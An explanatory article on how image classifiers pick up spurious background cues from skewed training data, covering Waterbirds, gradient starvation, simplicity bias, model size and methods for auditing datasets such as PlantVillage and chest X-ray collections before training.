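# Spurious features and subpopulation gaps in training data: how background cues become part of a learned class, from bird photographs to geophysical records

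## What a spurious feature is, and why average accuracy hides it

An image classifier learns from photographs that people have already labelled. Suppose someone trains one to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and every waterbird in the training photographs is over water. The model will probably do well on similar photographs, but it is likely to label a gull standing in a wood "landbird". No training photograph showed a waterbird away from water, so the water became part of the class. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe networks that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows on a beach, and a network that can label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

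The failure is hard to notice because people usually check accuracy averaged over a test set, which can stay above 90% while the model gets nearly every inland waterbird wrong.

### The terms

A *core feature* is a property of the input that is part of the label's meaning, such as the shape of a bird. A *spurious feature* is correlated with the label in the training data but is not part of its meaning, such as the water behind the bird. Each combination of label and spurious feature defines a *group*, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. In the *majority groups*, the bird appears on its usual background (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and in the *minority groups*, it appears on the other one (waterbirds on land, landbirds on water). A *group label* is an annotation that identifies an example's group. Many datasets have no group labels because nobody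 recorded the background.

A *subpopulation gap* is a kind of case that is rare in the training data, or absent from it, but occurs in use. If the data include even a few dozen inland waterbirds, the training procedure can use them and the builder can count them. If there are none, as in the opening example, "seabird" and "seabird over water" fit the data equally well.

*Standard training* minimises the average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. Write p₁ to p₄ for the shares of the training set that fall in the four groups, and L₁ to L₄ for the model's average loss on each. Standard training then looks for the model with the smallest value of

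average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄.

The procedure is not given the groups, but it still weights each one by its size. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a second quantity, the largest of L₁ to L₄, which does not depend on group size. The commonly used counterpart is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst.

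### Waterbirds, and a rule that never looks at the bird

Most research on the problem uses Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, among other data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They combined scenes from Places with bird photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which names each bird's species and marks its outline pixel by pixel. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes and mergansers) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each class went onto the matching background and 5% onto the other. For validation and testing, they split each class evenly between the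 two backgrounds. The dataset has some errors, but because the composites are constructed, researchers know exactly how strong the correlation between bird class and background is.

| Group | Training images | Validation images | A rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | wrong |
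| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | right |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | |

The rule in the last column ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" if the scene is water and "landbird" if it is land. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%), but on none of the images in the two minority groups. On the validation set, which differs only in its mix of groups, it is right on 467 + 133 = 600 of 1,199 images (50%). Answering "landbird" every time is right on 76.8% of the training images and 77.8% of the validation images, so the background rule is eighteen percentage points better on the training set and nearly twenty-eight points worse on the validation set.

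Average accuracy can hide failures on a small group because it weights each group by its share of the images. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, so a model that misclassified all of them and nothing else would still score 98.8%. On data with the same mix as the training set, a rule that uses only the background scores just five points below a perfect classifier, a gap that a developer might attribute to blurred photographs.

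Measurements on real networks confirm this. Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training on Waterbirds in three ways to ResNet-50, a widely used image network already trained on other photographs. Their average test accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, so the background rule would score 95.0% on the same scale.

| Standard training of ResNet-50 | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
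|---|---|---|
| Default settings, 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |

Average accuracy differs by 3.5 points across these three models, while worst-group accuracy differs by more than 53. The last model is slightly less accurate on average than the background rule and fails its worst group almost as completely, yet someone who saw only the middle column would think all three were good classifiers.

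Baselines vary considerably between laboratories. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, report 90.8% average and 73.2% worst-group accuracy for standard training, with a spread of 4.2 points in worst-group accuracy over three runs. Some of the difference between 97.3% and 90.8% could come from how each paper weights its average, so it is worth asking for the weights whenever a paper reports an average. Even with this variation in baselines, there is still a gap between average and worst-group accuracy.

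A spurious feature can also be a trait of the subject or a word in a text. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, Sagawa and colleagues found 94.8% average accuracy but only 41.1% worst-group accuracy. The label was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender; only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men. On MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the spurious feature was the presence of words like "never". Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

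The usual safeguard, testing on a randomly held-out part of the data, does little to expose a spurious feature. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on held-out images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the arrangement, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. Testing on held-out images can reveal *overfitting*, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples, but not reliance on a rule that works equally well on the training and held-out images.

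A second weakness of a random split is that it contains few examples from rare groups. If Waterbirds had kept the training proportions in its validation set, those 1,199 images would have included about 14 waterbirds on land, and each would have changed the group's accuracy by seven points. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the set because they made the images themselves, and they warn that validation data in a typical application would be skewed too.

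### A horse, and some tanks that probably never were

The pattern is older than computers. In the early 1900s a German schoolmaster, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. It also mattered whether the questioner knew the answer. People who knew it unconsciously tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped tapping at that change. Pfungst discovered this by comparing trials with and without the cue. More questions under the usual conditions would only have made Hans seem more capable. Researchers now use "Clever Hans" for a model that gets right answers from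 the wrong evidence.

Machine learning has its own parable, though the evidence for it is much weaker. An army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network passes its first tests but fails on a new batch, and someone realises that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story, concludes that this probably never happened. The versions disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, and even which pictures were the sunny ones. The earliest full version in print that it found is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who themselves called the story a legend. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate attempt to find the source, also found the 1992 text, which is too early to be based on the image collection that had seemed to be the story's origin.

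The tank story has some basis in real work. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published a system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964, and Kanal later recalled that it did well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote in 2013 that about half a century earlier, after a talk on tank detection, he had suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. The essay proposes that his suggestion came to be repeated as fact. It also points out that in another popular example, a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow, the makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

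The essay also argues that such stories exaggerate the danger, since classifiers usually lose only some of their accuracy on a new dataset. In one comparison from 2011, a car classifier's performance fell from 57% to 36%. The argument is fair about total collapse, but it again relies on an average, which can hide a failed group in a new dataset as easily as in the old one.

### Whether the world or the collection made the correlation

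In the tank story, the weather got into the data because of when somebody took the photographs, whereas water appears behind seabirds because they live near it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls the first kind of correlation *sampling-induced* and the second *world-induced*. It illustrates the first with a photographer's signature that appears on the waterbird pictures but on none of the landbird pictures.

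The best-known case of the sampling kind comes from medicine. In 2018 Zech and colleagues studied networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospitals. Bell and Wang (2026) recount in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which sits in a slightly different position at each hospital. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this helped because the network could identify the hospital almost perfectly and the hospitals had different rates of pneumonia, so the rate alone gave a reasonably good prediction across the pooled scans. The rate doesn't help distinguish between patients at the same hospital, and the network did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. Taking photographs with one camera or in one season can create the same kind of misleading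 association. For example, a camera trap left in one spot photographs every passing animal against that spot's scenery, so the scenery becomes associated with those animals.

The origin of a spurious correlation matters because it determines what more data will do. Adding data from a second hospital with a different case rate weakens a correlation that the first hospital created, but collecting more seabird photographs in the same way also adds more water backgrounds. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, and it is hard to see why they would for correlations that exist in the world. The correlation in the Waterbirds dataset has both origins, since it reflects a real tendency whose rate the dataset's makers fixed at 95%.

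### When the background is fair evidence

A birdwatcher trying to identify a bird in a blurred photograph will reasonably consider where she took it. People recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, though Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context harms human judgements much less than a network's. So it is sometimes reasonable for a model to use context.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task is to classify habitats, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's own features are spurious. The harder case is when the label refers to the kind of bird but the background is still informative. In the counts above, waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training set but only 1.6% of its photographs with a land background, or odds of about 62 to 1 against. Someone who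 cared only about average accuracy on that mixture would be right to require very strong evidence from the bird's shape before labelling a bird on land a waterbird. In the validation set, waterbirds make up 22% of the photographs on each background, so the background carries no information and the same caution is a mistake. Whether a model should use the background therefore depends on which mixture it will meet and on how serious it is to misclassify a waterbird on land.

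Researchers do not agree on what "spurious" should mean. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but comes from coincidence or a third factor that drives both quantities. One can test for this by changing one quantity and seeing whether the other changes. Moving a gull to a forest, for example, does not change its species. But Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tide and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon, though neither affects the other. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well as long as the moon continued to affect both.

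In practice, few people who build classifiers use the causal sense. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found it in 12 of them, or 4%. In the others, the objection to a correlation was that it fails to generalise to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or would not be used by a human (18%), and many papers gave more than one of these reasons. Each of these objections leaves something unspecified. No correlation holds under every possible change of data, so a claim about generalisation needs to specify the new data, which papers rarely do. Relevance can depend on little more than the list of permitted answers. In one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, a person poses with a fish, and only the fish is relevant because the list includes "tench" but not "angler".

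A narrower dispute concerns how strongly a spurious feature can predict the label. The formal definition by Ye and colleagues describes a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The opening example supports the second definition, because every seabird was over water, so water predicted the label perfectly but was still the wrong feature to learn.

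The task-relative sense seems more usable for building or judging a model, because the causal structure behind a set of photographs is almost never known and a fixed dataset does not allow interventions that would reveal it. However, the definition depends on how well the task is stated. Bell and Wang remark that researchers typically investigate spuriousness only after a test set has exposed a failure, and at that point anything that went wrong can be called spurious. It is safer to write down before training what the label means and where the model will run. For a survey of seabirds driven inland by storms, this would have ruled out the background as a cue from the start, because the birds the survey most needs to find are away from their usual habitat.

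## Why training picks up the background

A network may rely on the water to identify a waterbird even though the bird's shape is enough. One reason, which applies to many real datasets, is that the shape is hard to make out in some photographs and the background supplies the missing information. But standard training can also favour the background when the core feature is perfectly reliable. A model with two weights is enough to show how.

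### A model with two weights

Let the label be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The core feature has size 1 and always agrees with the label. The spurious feature has size 3, and its sign agrees with the label in 95% of the training examples, the same share as in Waterbirds. The model multiplies the core feature by a weight c and the spurious feature by a weight s, adds the two, and answers "waterbird" if the sum is positive. Multiplying that sum by the label gives the example's *margin*, which is positive when the answer is right:

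majority margin = c + 3s

minority margin = c − 3s

With c = 1 and s = 0 the model classifies everything correctly, so it has no need of the spurious feature.

Standard training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss. The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Under this loss each example pulls on the weights with a strength of 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of the right answer. At the start every example pulls equally, and the average push on each weight (the size of the gradient) is

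push on c = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

push on s = 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35.

A first step of size 0.1 therefore gives c = 0.05 and s = 0.135. The majority margin is 0.455 and the minority margin is −0.355, so the model gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong. This step increases each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's size multiplied by how much more often it agrees with the label than disagrees. Because the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, its weight would increase more even if it agreed with the label only 70% of the time.

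The minority examples pull the spurious weight down, but for each of them, nineteen majority examples pull it up. The weight stops rising only when each minority example pulls nineteen times as hard as each majority example. An example's pull equals the probability the model gives to the wrong label, so it cannot exceed 1. The pull of each majority example must therefore have fallen below 1/19, so the model already gives the right label a probability of at least about 95% on the majority. In a numerical calculation, the spurious weight rises for about 50 steps, to roughly 0.8, and the model misclassifies the minority examples for about 230 steps.

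### Why the core feature is slow to catch up

The core weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly. By the fiftieth step, the push on it has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.09, because the background has already made the loss small on the majority examples, even though they contain as much information about shape as any others. This effect is called *gradient starvation*, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced for cases where a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of a feature present in only some of them.

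Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy loss (called logistic loss for two classes) when two features of unequal strength are coupled, meaning that the same examples carry both. The proof covers two classes, two weakly coupled features, and very wide networks that behave almost like linear models.

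Pezeshki and colleagues' demonstration used points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could just separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training did not bring the curve back, and neither did several standard remedies for overfitting. They also note that if the dominant feature is still reliable in use, starvation helps by keeping the network from fitting weaker features that might be noise.

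With enough training, the two-weight model relies mainly on the core feature, but the shift is extremely slow. The spurious weight settles near 0.49 (ln 19 ÷ 6) instead of returning to zero, and its influence fades only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the training time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed this four-group problem for any size of spurious feature and any rate of agreement. They called the effect a *statistical skew* and proved that the spurious feature's share of the output shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. At that rate, halving the share requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

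Researchers checked that this happens in real networks by changing only the number of majority examples. They made two copies of an image set and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in the first copy and disagreed with it in the second. Then they duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second ten to one. The duplicates contained no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. So near-identical majority images, such as consecutive frames from one camera, can probably do harm even if they add no new information.

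### The smallest weights that fit

If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss, run indefinitely, gradually approaches the smallest-norm weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, up to an overall scale. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Nagarajan and colleagues and the work on model size described below both build on this result.

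If a training set has no minority examples, like the one in which every seabird was over water, the only requirement is c + 3s ≥ 1. A unit of s adds three times as much margin as a unit of c, so the weights with the smallest sum of squares are c = 0.1 and s = 0.3, and that sum is 0.1. Using the core feature alone would require c = 1, whose square is ten times as large. On a minority example the margin is c − 3s = 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model gets every inland waterbird wrong.

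Minority examples add a second requirement, c − 3s ≥ 1. Summing the two inequalities gives c ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is c = 1 and s = 0. A single minority example is enough to produce this solution, however many majority examples there are. If nothing else affected training, one photograph of a gull in a wood would eventually stop the model from relying on the background, and the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set would be more than enough.

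### When the model can memorise

Real photographs differ in thousands of incidental ways, such as a particular branch or the grain of the sensor. A large network can use these details to classify one photograph correctly without learning anything that applies to the next. We can represent these details by giving each training example a private direction of length r, which no other example shares. A weight v on that direction adds rv to the example's margin and nothing to any other's. A larger r makes memorising easier, because a smaller v adds the same margin.

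Suppose there are m minority examples and very many majority ones. Memorising the whole majority would require too many private weights, so the shared weights have to fit it, and c + 3s = 1. Substituting c = 1 − 3s, the shared weights give a minority example a margin of 1 − 6s. It needs a margin of 1, so its private weight must supply the missing 6s, which takes v = 6s/r. The quantity to minimise is then the sum of all the squares:

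(1 − 3s)² + s² + 36ms²/r².

Setting its derivative to zero gives

s = 6 / (20 + 72m/r²).

With m = 0 this is 0.3, as before, and it approaches zero as m grows. A new minority example has its own incidental details, and the model puts no weight on them, so the example's margin is 1 − 6s. The model classifies it correctly only if s is below 1/6, which requires m > 2r²/9. For r = 10, m must exceed 22.2.

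| Minority examples in training (r = 10) | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin on those examples | Margin on an unseen minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | none to fit | −0.80 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 1 | −0.32 |
| 22 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1 | −0.004 |
| 23 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.61 |

In every row the model fits its training data perfectly, so the training error is the same whether the model has learned the shape or uses the background and has memorised the exceptions. When there are few exceptions, memorising them takes less weight than switching the model to the core feature. Each new exception adds to the weight required, until fitting all the examples with the core feature takes less. The number of minority examples needed for the switch grows with the square of r, so doubling r to 20 raises it from 23 to 89.

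The derivation assumed an unlimited majority. With a finite number n of majority examples, the exact condition for getting unseen minority cases right is

36m/r² + 10m/n > 8.

If the majority is nineteen times the minority and r = 10, the threshold drops only slightly, to 21 examples, so the simpler formula is a reasonable approximation here. The second term also shows that removing majority examples can help. Ten minority examples are too few when there are 190 majority examples but enough when there are 22, because the model can then memorise some of the majority too and gains less from using the background. These numbers illustrate the trade-off but can't be used to decide how many inland waterbirds to photograph, because nobody can measure r in an image network.

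*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares methods for repairing models that rely on shortcuts. Delzer and Bender remark that a network can easily overfit the few minority samples, so these samples do not stop it from learning the shortcut.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a more general version, which they call a *geometric skew*. They measured the norm of the smallest weights that could classify handwritten digits without any spurious feature, and found that it grew with the number of training examples. They suspect this is because larger samples include more hard cases, but they leave the question open. Small weights are therefore enough to fit a small minority group by itself. The smallest overall solution uses the spurious feature for the majority and a modest set of other weights for the minority.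 The two-weight model with private directions shows the same pattern. For r = 10, the squared weights needed to fit ten examples without the spurious feature sum to 0.09, while those for a very large set sum to nearly 1.

They also proved that, within a class of deliberately easy problems, linear models do not rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent. They do not claim this for deep networks on harder data, where they expect other causes as well. They leave open whether one remedy could address all these causes.

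### Larger models

If memorising is part of the problem, a larger model might do worse, since it can memorise more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, a follow-up to the paper that introduced Waterbirds. They trained a ResNet-10, a small image network, on the CelebA portraits at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and fitted a linear classifier to those combinations.

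Bigger models were worse for minority groups only when Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the loss so that each group counted equally, however few examples it had. They used this reweighting in their main experiments and ran standard training separately. People often cite the result without this condition.

| | CelebA, worst-group test error | Waterbirds, worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
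| Reweighted, large models with no training error | over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Standard training | over 50% at every size | about 44% across sizes |

Under standard training, model size made little difference to the worst group's error, which stayed high. Average error fell as models grew, reaching 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, so choosing by average error alone would lead to the largest model.

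The argument about smallest weights also explains the reweighted models. A small model cannot memorise the minority examples, so when they count more, it can reduce its loss only by using a feature that works for them too. A large model can fit every example exactly, and training then approaches the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of 1. That requirement is the same whether an example counts once or fifty times, so reweighting no longer affects where training ends up.

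They checked this on artificial data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in majority groups. Small models reached a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large ones levelled off at about 55%. Increasing model size no longer did harm when they replaced the spurious signal with noise or made the groups equal in size. It did more harm when the majority was larger or the spurious feature was more informative than the core feature.

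Their proof assumes that the core feature is noisy, which the two-weight model does not. Under this assumption, a model that relies on the core feature must memorise a fixed fraction of all the examples, while one that relies on the spurious feature need memorise only the minority. They say that the core feature will not always be noisy, and that it might instead be accurate but need large weights. This is the case in the two-weight model, which also leads to a preference for the spurious feature.

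*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses standard training, which minimises the ordinary average loss, and notes that the earlier result on size concerned reweighting. It measures reliance on the spurious part of the input by how closely the model's output follows an example's label when only that part comes from the example. The paper proves a trade-off between this reliance and the test loss, which implies that some reliance can improve performance on data like the training data. It also connects very large nonlinear models to linear regression with a penalty on the weights, so the linear analysis can also estimate their reliance. If the trade-off carries over to practical networks, choosing a model by its average score on held-out data could favour models that use the background.

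### Simple features

Both features in the two-weight model are equally simple because the model can use either with a single weight. In photographs, one feature may take much more computation to use than the other, and networks tend to rely on the simpler one, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data to measure this bias. They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes with it. The simplest feature needed one straight cut, while the complex ones had the classes alternating in five or seven bands.

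They then randomised one set of features at a time. One network was trained on one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which perfectly predicted the class. Randomising the simple feature reduced its accuracy to chance, while randomising all 249 others made no difference. They also made images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

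Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one predicts the label better. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a simple feature that could predict the label only 95% of the time and seven-band features that predicted it perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. When that feature was removed, the same networks learned the others and reached 100%. The preference for the simple feature therefore reduced accuracy even on data drawn in the same way as the training data.

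It is less clear how far these results apply to natural photographs. The networks in these experiments ignored the complex features entirely, but other work finds that networks trained on data such as Waterbirds also learn the core feature. The researchers also presented the idea that spurious features are simple as a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are very different from the networks people use on photographs.

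*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can make a model less accurate on one group just because that group's examples are more complex for the model, even when the groups have equal numbers of examples and there is no obvious shortcut.

### Availability and predictivity

Simplicity is one of several properties that can make a feature easy for a network to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) group these properties under *availability*, how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. They contrast availability with *predictivity*, how reliably the feature indicates the label. In the two-weight model, the spurious feature is less predictive than the core feature (95% versus 100%) but more available, because it is three times as large.

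Their experiments varied how predictive a feature was separately from how available it was to the network. They generated examples with a core feature that was 90% predictive and a spurious feature that was at most 90% predictive, mixed both into 100 input numbers, and made the spurious feature more available by making it up to 64 times larger. Because the spurious feature carried some information, some use of it was justified, so they compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Their measure of excess reliance runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the network used the spurious feature as much as the best classifier did. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive, and one example network scored 0.53.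 Deeper networks showed a larger bias.

Linear models showed almost no such bias, which seems to contradict the two-weight example. The difference probably comes from the loss and the amount of memorising. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, and with ample data the best linear fit under squared error does not depend on a feature's scale, because a feature twice as large gets half the weight. Their proof that linear networks are unbiased also uses an approximation for very wide networks. The two-weight model also has no lasting bias if it is trained indefinitely on data that includes noiseless minority examples. Its bias comes from stopping early, from having no minority examples, or from being able to memorise them. A network with a hidden layer of nonlinear units can be biased without any of these conditions, and in Hermann and colleagues' theory it always favours the more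 available of two equally predictive features.

They then tested images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. The network favoured the colour of the shape that covered more pixels. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even if it predicted the label less reliably. On Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. The network was therefore relying on the background more than its predictive value justified.

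In a last set of tests they altered both the pictures and how well the background predicted the label. Accuracy on birds against the wrong background rose when they enlarged the bird, turned the background grey or removed patches of it, and such changes also affected pretrained networks. Two datasets with the same 95% correlation can therefore carry quite different risks, and one with small birds against wide, colourful scenery is probably the more dangerous.

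## Auditing the training data before training

Anyone who has the training data can look for spurious features and missing cases before training a model. The work takes a few tables and some knowledge of how the data came together:

1. Write down how people collected each class: who made the records, where, when, with what equipment and for what purpose.
2. List every attribute that could separate the classes without being part of what the label means. Place, device, season, source and annotator belong on almost any list.
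3. Cross-tabulate each attribute with the label by counting the examples for every combination of the two. Each cell of the table is one group.
4. Mark the cells that are empty or nearly empty.
5. Decide which of those cells will occur in use, and how much an error there would cost.

### Filling in the table

The way a dataset is collected sometimes leaves classes with no examples from a particular setting. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, describes an enlarged collection of plant-disease photographs with 58 classes, of which 18 had only field photographs and 28 had only laboratory ones. A table of class against setting would therefore have 46 empty cells out of 116. A model could tell any field-only class from any laboratory-only class by the setting alone.

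More often the cells are merely uneven. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives disease rates for four public collections of chest X-rays, each from a different hospital. The counts in this table follow from the paper's rates and rounded totals.

| | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 243,000 | 192,000 | 113,000 | 100,000 |
| Pneumonia | 6.82% (16,600) | 2.43% (4,700) | 1.31% (1,500) | 4.84% (4,800) |
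| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 4.19% (10,200) | 9.25% (17,800) | 4.66% (5,300) | 0.31% (310) |

PadChest has about 310 images with pneumothorax. In a pool of CheXpert and PadChest, an image from CheXpert is thirty times as likely to show the condition as one from PadChest, so the hospital is a strong cue. MIMIC and NIH have nearly equal rates of pneumothorax, but their rates of pneumonia differ by a factor of five. A pair of sources can therefore be harmless for one label and risky for another, so each label needs its own table of rates by source.

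For a rare label, comparing rates is better than comparing accuracies. A rule that used only the hospital would predict "no pneumothorax" at all four hospitals, and so would a rule that ignored the hospital. The two rules would have the same accuracy, even though the rate of pneumothorax differs by a factor of thirty across the hospitals.

Many attributes are not in any file, so someone has to record them by hand for a random sample from each class. If 5% of the waterbirds are on land, as in the Waterbirds training set, a random sample of 60 waterbirds has about a 95% chance of including at least one on land. If a random sample of 300 includes none, the share of waterbirds on land is probably below 1%.

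The counts should reflect independent occasions. A wildlife camera often takes several frames of the same animal within seconds, so 200 frames from one night are closer to one example than to 200. The audit should also check whether the same images appear in both the training and test data. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) found that 1,039 of 21,640 candidate test images (4.8%) for a classifier of British wildlife were already in the training archive. He removed every sequence that contained one of these images, which left 20,212 images.

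The table can't show which empty cells matter, so someone who knows where the model will be used has to decide, preferably before seeing any results. Photographs of polar bears in a desert are unnecessary, for example, but a survey of storm-driven seabirds does need gulls in woods. Combining attributes also quickly reduces the number of examples per cell, since 15 species at 20 cameras in four seasons make 1,200 cells. A practical compromise is to tabulate attributes singly and combine only those that are likely to interact.

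### Training on the background alone

A cross-tabulation covers only the attributes that somebody thought of, but the background-only test can pick up others. The auditor removes the object from every image, keeps the labels, trains a model on what is left and checks whether its accuracy on held-out images is above chance.

The best-known result of this kind concerns PlantVillage, a set of 54,305 photographs of single leaves in 38 classes, each of which is either a crop with a particular disease or a healthy crop. Its makers picked the leaves, laid them on a grey or black surface and photographed them outdoors with one camera. Most published models exceed 98% accuracy on PlantVillage.

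Noyan kept only eight pixels of each PlantVillage photograph, one at each corner and one at the middle of each side. He trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 80% of the images, using the software's default settings. It classified 49.0% of the remaining images correctly, while guessing among the 38 classes would give 2.6%. As a control, he repeated the test on MNIST, a set of centred handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds. Accuracy there was 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The high score on PlantVillage therefore came from the photographs, not the method.

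A grey surface has no natural connection to potato blight, so Noyan attributes the result to *capture bias*, the traces that the device, the light and the photographer's habits leave in an image. These traces affect the leaf as well as the surface, so cutting out the background may not remove them. He tested this by giving a model only one number per image, its blurriness. The model scored 11.7% on the full photographs and 10.0% after he removed the backgrounds.

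These blur results are weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result because the 2.6% expected from guessing assumes classes of equal size. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, used a 15-class version of PlantVillage in which the largest class has 3,209 of 20,638 images. Always predicting that class would be right for 15.5% of the images, more than twice the 6.7% expected from guessing. An auditor should therefore compare a background-only score with the largest class's share as well as with the guessing rate. Unequal class sizes could not plausibly explain the eight-pixel score of 49%, but they could account for part of a score near 10%.

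A score well above both baselines shows that the data contain a usable cue outside the object. A model trained on whole images may not use that cue, however, and the cue may not be spurious, since some backgrounds are legitimate evidence for the task. A score at chance doesn't rule out a cue, because eight pixels can't show texture and a weak model can miss a pattern that a large network would find.

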